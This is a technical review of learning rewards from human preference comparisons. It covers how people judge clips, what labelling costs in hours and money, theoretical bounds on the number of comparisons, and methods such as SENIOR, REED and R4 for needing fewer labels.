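Human labels gave 87% of the improvement over the zero-reward baseline that simulated labels gave. The whole shortfall came from the two Walker sets. On the other five sets, human labels scored an average of 0.4 points higher. On the mixed Walker recordings, the agent with human labels did worse than one with no reward information. A few odd answers could be enough to cause that, because the method copies ten labels across thousands of pairs.

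The simulated results for Plate Slide and Sweep Into are identical and need checking. Elsewhere in the paper, Sweep Into has the same average but a spread of 7.4, so probably only the spread is wrong, and the overall average of 78.6 should still be correct.

The comparison also leaves out a set of Hopper recordings on which simulated labels failed with every method, even in large numbers. The researchers used human labels for that set throughout, and VOTP scored 91.1. Including it would probably have favoured human labels. But Yuan and colleagues' results on Hopper recordings of the same type show that such an advantage can reverse with a different network. With IQL, crowd labels outscored simulated ones by 87.1 to 70.1 using the plain network, but trailed by 22.7 to 64.4 using the transformer.

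### What are people judging?

Labellers gave credit for approaching a car in Enduro and objected to deaths that lost no points in Montezuma's Revenge. They would have done neither if they had only added up the reward within each clip, as the standard reward model assumes. Both habits make sense if people also consider the agent's situation at the end of a clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) work out the alternative, that people judge by regret, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a clip is

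regret = V(start) − (S + V(end)),

where S is the total reward in the clip and V is the return that the best possible policy would collect from a given state onwards. The predicted probability of preferring clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)), so the clip with less regret usually wins.

Three invented clips of Pong, ignoring discounting, show where the two accounts part ways:

| Clip | S | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
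|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ball is already past the opponent, and the agent idles | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B: the agent gets into position for a difficult return | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| C: the agent moves out of reach of an easy ball | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

If people add up rewards, they should prefer A to B 73% of the time and split evenly between B and C. If they judge by regret, they should split evenly between A and B and prefer B to C 73% of the time. Summed reward credits the agent for a lucky start and ignores a mistake whose consequences come after the clip ends.

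Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better predicted people's choices between short stretches of driving in a grid-world delivery game. Regret predicted the choices better, and the rewards fitted under the regret assumption led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward equivalent to the true one, whereas answers based on summed reward fail to do so in several settings.

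The main objection is that a labeller may not know what the best behaviour is. In a small grid world with simple rules, people can work out the best route by looking. In Breakout, the best-known strategy is to tunnel behind the wall, and even the expert tester's demonstrations for the 2018 experiment don't include it. A labeller who has never thought of tunnelling will judge a clip against her own idea of good play, and the fitted reward will be limited by that idea. Regret is also harder to compute, because every change to the reward model changes what the best policy could achieve. Recomputing it is manageable in a grid world but takes a lot of computation on Atari.

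*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the standard method works even if people judge by regret. The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of how far each chosen action falls short of the best one. A model that adds up rewards can therefore fit these answers by giving the best action in each state 0 and every worse action a negative number. An agent trained on such a reward still learns the right policy, and it may learn faster because each mistake is penalised immediately. However, this holds only if the fit is close to perfect, because errors in the fitted values can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

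Yuan and colleagues' results are some indirect evidence that people don't simply add up rewards. With crowd labels, the transformer beat the plain network in eight of the nine rows of the D4RL table. With simulated labels, which are computed from summed rewards, it did so in only four. If the transformer were just a better network, it should have helped with both kinds of labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it captures key events in the way people do, which would be a third account of human preferences, separate from summed reward and regret. Many of the margins are small, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

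The 2025 follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, takes the opposite approach and changes how people label to suit the preference model. It tested three ways of doing so: showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip, training them to judge by one or the other, and rewording the question. All three significantly affected how people chose. The first requires a known reward function, so it can't be used on tasks that lack one. Anyone running a labelling session can use the other two, and can check them in a short pilot by showing people pairs like A and B, or B and C, and seeing which preference model their answers fit.

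## What the labels cost in hours and money

Most of the label counts in the experiments so far would take one person less than ten hours. At the wages researchers assumed in 2017, that is less than $100 a run. Organising the labellers and running the computers while they work often cost more.

### From comparisons to hours

At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, so their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes just over nine hours. The slower rate is safer for planning. Researchers gave 900 comparisons in under an hour to teach Hopper to backflip, but they knew exactly what they wanted to see.

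Several things add to these hours:

- Labellers have to read the instructions and, on Atari, play the game for five minutes first. With ten labellers, the practice alone takes 50 minutes.
- Pairs marked "can't tell" take time and yield no label. If labellers discard one pair in ten, 6,800 usable labels require about 7,560 answers, which adds an hour.
- Ties count as labels but usually carry less information. In the earlier example where only 270 of 6,800 comparisons showed anything about what earns points, each of those 270 would cost two minutes of labelling.
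- Labellers sometimes have to wait. The 2017 instructions warned that the server could run out of clips, in which case contractors had to wait a minute and refresh the page.

The effect of scheduling is harder to calculate. Contractors in the 2017 study booked slots in a spreadsheet and could start an Atari session up to 30 minutes early or late. A run of 50 million steps took about a day, so an agent could play about a million steps in that time.

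In 2018, human labelling sessions took place about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps. At that pace, a full run takes more than ten days and about 42 sessions. Under the full schedule, the first session after training starts would have about 565 comparisons and take 45 minutes, while the last would have about 58 and take less than five minutes. The labelling takes nine hours in total, but someone has to be available day and night for ten days. If labellers had to be paid for a full hour per session, the bill would cover 42 hours instead of nine.

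### How much of the play people see

The full 2018 schedule has 6,800 comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, so it covers at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of the run. At 15 steps per second, this is 6.3 hours of video from 926 hours of play. Showing a labeller every step once would take a million comparisons. At 750 comparisons an hour, that is about 1,330 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, for one run of one game.

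Christiano and colleagues say that learning a reward model cuts human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. The exact factor depends on whether one counts comparisons or the steps people watched. Their Atari agents received about one comparison for every 9,000 steps, but people watched about one step in 180.

These answers also carry very little information. A choice between left and right carries at most one bit, so 6,800 choices would fit into 850 bytes. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour of human time, which was one of their reasons for adding demonstrations.

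### The bill

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing. The labour figure assumes 5,000 labels in five hours at the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour. The computing figure is for one day on a machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card, rented at about $700 a month. At 750 labels an hour, the 5,000 labels would take 6.7 hours and cost $48.

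They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as the labels. This is reasonable at their prices, since halving the labels would save $18 out of $61. But the conclusion depends on using tasks that anyone can learn to judge in five minutes. If labellers were paid $40 an hour, five hours would cost $200 and labour would be nearly 90% of the bill.

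The 2017 prices are only of historical interest now, but the calculation is easy to repeat:

cost = (labels / labels per hour) × wage + machine hours × price per machine hour.

At 750 labels an hour, 1,000 labels cost 1.33 times the hourly wage. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the full 6,800 labels cost $181. On a one-day run, computing would cost more than labour only if the machine cost more than $7.55 an hour.

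Computing makes up more of the cost when a run is slower. The ten-day schedule from 2018 would cost about $240 in computing at the 2017 machine price, and $66 in labour at the minimum wage. Using fewer labels would reduce that total only slightly, so a faster learning algorithm would save more.

These figures are for one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, most of it on finding bugs and testing ideas, and that is a better guide to what a first attempt costs. Debugging with human labels would be wasteful, because each run produces its own clips and needs fresh labels. Simulated labels cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to hire people only once the code works with simulated labels.

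Experimenters rarely repeat human-labelled runs. Two more runs for each of the seven Atari games would have taken 77,000 labels, or about 103 hours of labelling, which would have cost roughly $750 at the 2017 minimum wage. Recruiting people and keeping them on schedule was probably a greater obstacle than wages.

### What the hours bought

The table converts all labels to hours at a rate of 750 an hour. Where a program gave the labels, the table shows the hours a person would need to give the same number.

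| Task | Labels | Labeller | Hours | Baseline matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks, 2017 | 700 | Human | 0.9 | Nearly |
| Eight robot tasks, 2017 | 1,400 | Simulated | 1.9 | Yes |
| Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped (PEBBLE, 2021) | 1,400 | Simulated | 1.9 | Yes |
| Four Meta-World tasks (PEBBLE, 2021) | 2,500 to 10,000 | Simulated | 3.3 to 13 | Yes |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open (PEBBLE, 2021) | 25,000 to 50,000 | Simulated | 33 to 67 | Yes |
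| Pong, BeamRider, 2017 | 3,300 | Simulated | 4.4 | Yes, or close |
| Seaquest, Q\*bert, 2017 | 5,500 | Simulated | 7.3 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout, Space Invaders, 2017 | 5,500 | Simulated | 7.3 | No |
| Enduro, 2017 | 5,500 | Human | 7.3 | Beaten |
| Q\*bert, 2017 | 5,500 | Human | 7.3 | No |
| Pong, Private Eye, 2018 | 6,800 | Simulated | 9.1 | Beaten |
| Seven other Atari games, 2018 | 6,800 | Simulated | 9.1 | No |

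The 2018 agents also had 1,000 automatic labels and recordings of an expert's play, which took 12 to 84 minutes per game to produce. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a human experiment would take 1.7 to 2 times the hours in the simulated rows. The locomotion tasks would then need up to 2,800 labels instead of 1,400, which would still take less than four hours.

Hours of labelling predict success poorly across tasks. The drawer-opening task took several times as many labels as any Atari game and matched its baseline. Breakout got more labels than Pong but did not match its baseline.

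Collecting more labels for the same game does not reliably improve the score. Going from the smallest 2018 schedule to the full one takes an extra 7.6 hours of labeling. Without demonstrations, those hours would not have raised the score in Pong or Hero, and in BeamRider the score fell after an early peak. With demonstrations, agents did best on the full schedule in more than half of the nine games.

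Testing smaller budgets first, to see whether more labels help, also uses labels. The agent needs its labels during training, so each budget requires a separate run. The three reduced schedules together use 6,233 labels, nearly as many as the full one. Running only the two smallest uses 2,833 labels, or under four hours of labeling, and is enough for a first look at the trend.

### What theory says about the number of comparisons

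Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask whether learning from preferences is harder in principle than learning from rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They prove that for many kinds of preference it is not much harder. Their method places an extra program between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

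1. The algorithm plays an episode and requests its reward.
2. The program keeps every candidate reward function that fits the answers so far. If these nearly agree on how much better the episode is than a fixed reference episode, it returns that difference without a new comparison.
3. If they disagree, the labeller compares the episode with the reference many times. The program converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the candidates that no longer fit.

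The algorithm needs exactly as much play as it would with the true reward. The number of comparisons is at most about

d² / (α² g²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d measures how complicated the set of candidate rewards is. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of features. The tolerance g is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can bear and still find a nearly optimal policy. The last quantity, α, comes from the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, and is the curve's smallest slope.

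The formula does not include the length of training. Labelling every episode would make the number of labels grow with the amount of play, whereas this method collects labels only when the answer is in doubt. The number of labels also grows slowly under the Atari schedules, though nobody derived those schedules from this theorem. Under the 2018 schedule, doubling a run from 50 to 100 million steps would add about 1,700 labels, an increase of roughly a quarter.

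The proof makes three assumptions. The true reward must be among the candidates. The link function must be known, give a probability of one half when the rewards are equal, and have a slope of at least α everywhere. The learning algorithm must be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy even when the rewards are slightly wrong.

### Why the theorem does not predict the Atari gap

A simulated labeller breaks the second assumption. It always picks the clip with more points, so its link function is a step, flat everywhere except at zero. Wang and colleagues show with a small example that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. There are three outcomes, and the labeller always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. One action leads to the first or third outcome with equal chances, and the other leads to the second for certain. These two sets of rewards both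 fit every answer:

| Rewards for the three outcomes | Average for the gamble | Reward for the certain outcome | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | Certain outcome |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Gamble |

Collecting more answers cannot distinguish between them, no matter how many are added. This is the same difficulty as telling a 10-point difference from a 90-point one, and most of the Atari results come from labels of this kind.

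Human labellers do make mistakes on close calls, but nobody knows their link function. That can matter even with unlimited data. Suppose people prefer the first outcome to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The usual Bradley-Terry curve explains this with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A slightly different curve explains it equally well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. For a gamble with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third, the average is −0.024 under the first set and 0.005 under the second, so the best action changes. (The published proof has the two chances the other way round, but then the certain outcome is better under both sets.)

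The third assumption also fails. A2C and DQN are not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy on Atari even with the true reward, and A2C failed to learn Enduro from the game score. A program also cannot keep every neural network that fits the answers. The three reward models in the 2017 ensemble are a crude substitute, and choosing questions by their disagreement did not reliably help.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is far too loose to use as a budget. For a small task with 16 positions, four actions and 20 steps per episode, where the labeller compares single steps, it takes the form

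H²S²A² / (α²ε²),

with H the number of steps, S the number of positions, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall in return. Taking ε = 1 and α = 0.2 gives about 41 million comparisons, before constants and logarithms. A person could label such a toy task completely in an afternoon. The formula describes how the worst case grows, for example that doubling d at most quadruples the comparisons, and says little about how many a particular game needs.

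The factor 1/α² can also become very large, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the difference in reward increases. It is about 26 if differences never exceed 1, 22,600 if they reach 5, and 485 million if they reach 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the bound grow exponentially with episode length, and conjecture that a less pessimistic measure of the slope would help.

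Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain where the growth comes from and prove that an algorithm for language models can avoid it. Suppose a labeller compares two behaviours, worth 5 and 6, with a weak reference worth 0. The behaviours win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling such similar rates apart takes hundreds of comparisons. Against a reference worth 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and a handful of comparisons begins to show the difference. The algorithm therefore periodically replaces its reference policy with a better one, so the number of comparisons grows polynomially with the range of rewards.

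That result is for language models, and nobody has tested it on Atari, but it suggests that comparing a skilled agent's clips only with clips from its first clumsy attempts would waste most of a labeller's time. The standard method partly avoids this because it usually pairs clips from the same stage of training.

A later paper, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a bound on regret, the total return lost while learning. The bound matches the best known bounds for comparable reward-based methods except for an extra factor of √κ, where κ grows as the link function gets flatter. "Not much harder" is therefore a misleading summary when nearly all of the labeller's choices are certain in advance, though it is fair when the choices are informative.

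### What it costs to write a formula instead

The engineered reward is free on Atari and Gym because someone else has already written it, but on a new task somebody has to design it, usually by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

They also watched 30 people design a reward. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, though seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour and received $40, with a $10 bonus for a top-ten result. The agent moved around a grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It had to stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm,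 its settings and a reward formula of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

The participants tried 4.1 formulas on average. Booth and colleagues then checked whether the best policy under each final formula also did best at the actual task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 formulas passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a formula that failed to express the task in at least one layout.

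The most common cause was rating each situation by itself and forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while walking to the food risks −1 a step if the agent becomes thirsty on the way.

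Many participants also fitted their formula too closely to one algorithm. Among the 22 who had tried several formulas and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a formula that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One abandoned a formula that scored about 138,000 with a version of DQN for one that scored about 1,000. In a separate experiment with 5,196 formulas, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed their ranking almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). A hand-tuned reward can therefore favour the baseline whose algorithm it was tuned for. This is less likely with Atari scores because they are older than the algorithms.

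The 30 sessions cost $1,200 before bonuses and produced 14 formulas that worked in every layout, or about $86 each. That is more than twice the $36 of labour for an Atari run in 2017. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the study used a single small task with a strict time limit, and no labellers taught the same task through comparisons.

Labellers might well have made the same mistake as the experts. Judging short clips also encourages people to rate each moment by itself, which can lead to problems like the "reward pits" on Atari. Booth and colleagues point to earlier research in which non-experts who rewarded an agent directly were just as short-sighted. The practical advantage of comparisons is that labellers don't have to be experts and can see what the agent does with its reward while there is still time to correct that reward.

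A reward formula costs nothing to reuse, while the standard comparison method needs new labels for every run, and agents trained on a frozen reward model often do badly. If an expert needs ten hours at $40 an hour to get a formula right, the same $400 would pay for the labelling on about 11 Atari runs at 2017 prices. Comparisons would then be cheaper for a single agent, but a laboratory that plans hundreds of runs on the same task would spend less on the formula, provided that the formula accurately expresses the task.

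## Ways to need fewer human labels

Useful labels can run short for several reasons, and methods for saving labels differ mainly in which reason they address. Demonstrations help when an agent never does anything worth comparing. Other methods choose better clips, learn more from each answer, or ask for more informative answers. A few replace some of the human labelers. Most recent methods extend PEBBLE, and their tests mainly use simulated labels on robot tasks.

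### Demonstrations for an agent that explores too little

Ibarz and colleagues compared agents on nine Atari games. Some agents only imitated an expert tester, some learned only from comparisons, and some did both. Some of the agents that did both also learned from automatic labels, in which the tester's play always ranked above the agent's early play. These labels required no human work.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so even with the fewest labels. In the games that are hard to explore, demonstrations also sharply cut the number of labels needed. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The tester's recorded Q\*bert demonstrations last 84 minutes, and 1,133 labels take about 90 minutes at 750 an hour. The total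 is under three hours of human time, compared with about nine hours for 6,800 labels.

Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The estimate includes the time spent recording the demonstrations, but the labelling hours are converted from simulated labels. People provided labels only for agents that also had demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much time demonstrations save when people do the labelling.

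One recording may be enough to improve scores. Where demonstrations helped, using a fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, improved scores significantly, and using half did about as well as using the full set.

Demonstrations can also hurt performance, as they clearly did in Enduro and Breakout. In Enduro, the imitation term in the agent's loss pulled the agent towards the actions of a worse driver. In Breakout, the automatic labels lowered the score because they always favoured a tester who never sent the ball behind the wall.

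Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation term during training. Performance improved in Enduro but dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the tester's guidance. The right choice therefore depends on whether the agent outperforms the demonstrator. On a task without a score, an experimenter could check this by mixing some demonstration clips into the ordinary comparisons without marking them. Once labellers regularly prefer the agent's clips, the experimenter can remove the imitation term.

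### Better questions

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips on which their three reward models disagreed, but this did not reliably work better than choosing pairs at random. This may be because reward models can disagree about behaviour that no longer matters. If the agent has already learned to run, a human label comparing two ways of falling over may correct the reward models without changing what the agent does next.

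QPA addresses this by choosing clips from recent play. The version tested in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) drew clips from a small buffer of 30 or 60 recent trajectories, which also supplied half of the agent's training steps. Results in two later comparisons are mixed. Ni and colleagues found that QPA and PEBBLE had the same average success rate, 53%, on six Meta-World tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE on three of six Control Suite tasks and lower on the other three. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have less reason to tune QPA well.

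Ni and colleagues' own method, SENIOR, looks for pairs that a person could easily tell apart. A clip of a robot arm that hardly moves may score high on uncertainty, but it says little about the task. SENIOR filters a random set of pairs in two steps:

1. It estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. A gripper that stays in one place gives a high density at every step. The program adds up the densities over both clips and keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest totals, which show the most movement.
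2. It finds the main direction of movement in each clip, v₁ and v₂, and computes d = v₁ · v₂. This is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The program asks about the pairs with the lowest d.

(The standard calculation finds a line of movement but not which way along it the gripper went. It can separate a lift from a sideways push, but not reliably a reach from a retreat.)

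SENIOR also changes exploration by adding a gradually fading bonus for gripper positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent behavior. Either change alone improved on the underlying method, and the two together worked best.

Ni and colleagues used 250 comparisons on four of the tasks and 1,000 on Door Open and Door Unlock, with five runs each. After a million steps, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, and adding SENIOR to Meta-Reward-Net raised the rate from 54% to 97%. On Door Lock, SENIOR with Meta-Reward-Net succeeded nearly every time with 250 comparisons, which took about 20 minutes to label, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

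These large gains don't test the reason for the design, because a scripted labeller answered every question from the engineered reward and could compare even similar clips without difficulty. SENIOR might therefore help people more than it helps the script. But performance fell dramatically on the two tasks where Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, which is the upper end of the error rate Ibarz and colleagues saw in people. SENIOR's experiments on a physical robot arm tested whether policies trained in simulation still worked there, so they don't provide evidence about human labels.

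A third approach tries to distinguish the reward model's uncertainty from a tie between clips. PEBBLE selects pairs for which the predicted probability is close to one half, but that prediction can mean either that the clips are equally good or that the model cannot predict which is better. A human label is worth collecting only in the second case.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, separate the two cases with a Laplace approximation. After fitting the reward model, they measure how quickly the loss rises when the weights of its last layer move away from their best values. A steep rise means that the labels have pinned a weight down. If H is the matrix of these curvatures, the uncertainty about the weights is roughly a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. The variance of the predicted gap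 between two clips is then

(f₁ − f₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (f₁ − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the inputs to the last layer, added up over each clip. Suppose the predicted gap is 0 for two pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. The first is almost certainly a close call. In the second, the labeller might prefer clip 1 anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time, even within one standard deviation, so that is the pair to ask about.

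Their program mixes this rule with one that favours comparisons between strong candidates. They tested it by optimising a mathematical function and by fitting a reward model for a small language model, where another model answered the comparison questions. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of unseen choices correctly, against 56.1% with random questions. With 3,500, it reached 63.5% against 54.9%, in a single run. All five mixtures of the two rules beat random questions in both tests. They did not train a game-playing or robot agent, so the method is only a candidate for Atari.

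### More learning from each label

By the end of a run, the program has stored hundreds of thousands of steps that nobody labelled. SURF uses the reward model to predict which clip a person would prefer in unlabelled pairs, and adds the confident predictions to the training data as pseudo-labels, treating them like human answers. It also makes altered copies of the labelled clips. If the reward model is confidently wrong, training on its own predictions can reinforce the error.

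REED gets something from the unlabelled steps without guessing any answers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, start from the observation that people judge actions by their outcomes, whereas an ordinary reward model has to learn from a few labels which actions have which outcomes. REED teaches it that part first. Combined with PEBBLE, each labelling session goes like this:

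1. The program collects every step the agent has stored, as triples of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. One network turns s into a list of numbers, another does the same for a, and a third combines the two into a single list, z.
3. A simple layer predicts from z what the first network will produce for s′. Training makes the prediction more accurate.
4. The program copies the networks that produce z into the reward model.
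5. It picks pairs on which three reward models disagree, and the labeller compares them.
6. The reward model, now a single linear layer on top of z, learns from the answers in the usual way.
7. The program recalculates the reward of every stored step, and the agent goes back to training.

In the version Metcalf and colleagues call distillation, the loss in step 3 is the negative cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual lists, after a further layer has shortened both. If the prediction is (0.6, 0.8) and the actual list is (1, 0), the loss is −0.6, and a perfect prediction gives −1. In the contrastive version, the prediction has to be closer to the true next state than to other states from the same batch.

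In fifty comparisons of 50-timestep clips, the labeller sees at most 5,000 timesteps, but steps 1 to 3 can use all of the agent's experience. Two actions that lead to the same place get similar values of z, so the reward model also learns about one from a label on the other.

The figures below are averages over ten runs with simulated labels. They give the agent's return as a percentage of the return SAC reached with the true reward at the same point in training, averaged over the whole run. A value above 100% can simply mean that the agent was ahead of SAC early in training.

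| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 21 | 47 | 66 | 62 |
| Walker | 500 | 74 | 78 | 86 | 90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 38 | 48 | 65 | 31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 56 | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 35 | 55 | 63 | 70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 86 | 56 | 88 | 94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 37 | 40 | Collapsed | 49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 66 | 68 | Collapsed | 65 |
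| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 15 | 25 | Collapsed | 21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 28 | 48 | Collapsed | 47 |

With 50 labels each, the distillation version of REED does much better than PEBBLE on Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah. Metcalf and colleagues say that REED needs only a tenth of the labels, but the distillation version with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 only on Quadruped. It fell somewhat short on Walker and well short on Cheetah. Their abstract credits REED with 83% on Quadruped from 50 labels, but in their table that result belongs to Meta-Reward-Net, and REED reaches at most 65%.

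The collapses happen because the networks can make every prediction perfect, with a loss of −1, by giving every state the same list of numbers, even though the model has then learned nothing. This happened on the robot-arm tasks, where successive observations are very similar. The contrastive version mostly avoids it, because a prediction that fits every state equally well doesn't identify the right one.

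To check whether the gain came from predicting outcomes, Metcalf and colleagues replaced step 3 with the task of recognising altered versions of the same image. With 50 labels, this barely improved results on Walker from camera images (5.6% against 5.5%).

A reward model can also overfit its labels. If the target probability for the preferred clip is exactly 1, the loss keeps pushing up the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards without limit. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) lower the target to 1 − λ in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*. With λ = 0.05, the loss is smallest at a gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and rises beyond it. Their method, SEER, also keeps the policy close to one based on actions the agent has already tried, so errors in the predicted rewards of untried actions do less harm. They report better results than PEBBLE,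 SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on puzzle games and robot tasks, especially with few labels.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

When both clips in a comparison are bad, the labeller can call a tie but can't indicate that she dislikes both. A rating on a ten-step scale records how good a clip is by her own standard, and it carries up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips. Ratings also imply many comparisons. For example, sorting 100 clips into five classes of 20 gives 4,000 pairs in which one clip is rated higher than the other.

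*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces R4, which learns from ratings without treating them as exact scores. At each training step, the program draws one clip from every class and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the labeller's classes. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

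((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67,

and it falls to zero when the order is right. An ordinary rank jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives training no direction to follow, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change gradually as the predicted returns move. The researchers prove that, with consistent ratings, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. This also means that ratings still leave the size of the differences partly open.

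They compared R4 with three methods that learn from comparisons. The scores are average final returns over five runs with simulated labels. On these tasks the highest possible return is 1,000:

| Task | R4 | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
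| Quadruped, run | 451 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

All four methods had the same labelling budget, with a rating and a comparison each counting as one label. The researchers point out that a comparison requires watching two clips, so R4's labeller would have watched half as many. PEBBLE had matched SAC on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons, so its low scores here presumably reflect a much smaller budget.

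R4 is ahead on every task, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls R4's lead over QPA on Walker (walk) significant, with a p-value of 0.005, but a Welch test on the printed averages and spreads, assuming five runs each, gives about 0.38. It also claims that R4 learns significantly faster than all the baselines on three tasks, but its tables meet its own threshold for significance only on Humanoid.

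The simulated rater also made unusually fine distinctions. On Cheetah, it began with 17 classes and put returns of 4 and 6 in different classes. The human raters in the same paper used between 4 and 12 classes.

In that study, eight people rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. For each person and task, the researchers fitted reward models to 100 ratings and trained new agents on them. R4 did better than an older rating method on both tasks, but the study had no group that gave comparisons. The Reacher agents averaged −27.7 and the recordings that people had rated averaged −13.3, so the agents did worse than the behaviour they learned from, much like those that Tien and colleagues trained on a fixed reward model.

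It is unsettled whether people find rating clips easier than comparing them. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were more consistent with them than with numerical scores. The R4 paper cites an earlier study in which people found rating less effortful, and its own participants put their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. R4 also tolerated small errors well. On a pendulum task, it did about as well with 80% of the ratings off by one class as the older method did with 10%. A short pilot that times the same people rating some clips and comparing others would settle the question for a particular task.

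### Machine labellers

Another model can provide the labels instead of a person, as the language model GPT-5-mini did for the walking robots in *MAPL*. Cercola and colleagues also used a model for this. For Atari, the natural choice would be a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

The main risk of using a model to label clips is that it repeats its mistakes. If it can't detect which side missed the ball in Pong, it may choose whichever clip has the longer rally, and 10,000 more labels will reinforce that error. The usual allowance for random answers doesn't protect against this. The model's labels also reflect its own standard of good play, which may match neither the score nor what the experimenter wants.

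It makes sense to have a person label 100 of the same pairs first, which takes about eight minutes. If the two sets of labels agree on 90 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably between 83% and 94%. The ten disagreements are worth watching one by one to see whether they are all the same mistake.

### Correcting a formula that is nearly right

When a flawed reward formula already exists, people can focus their labels on its flaws. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, add a learned correction to the formula.

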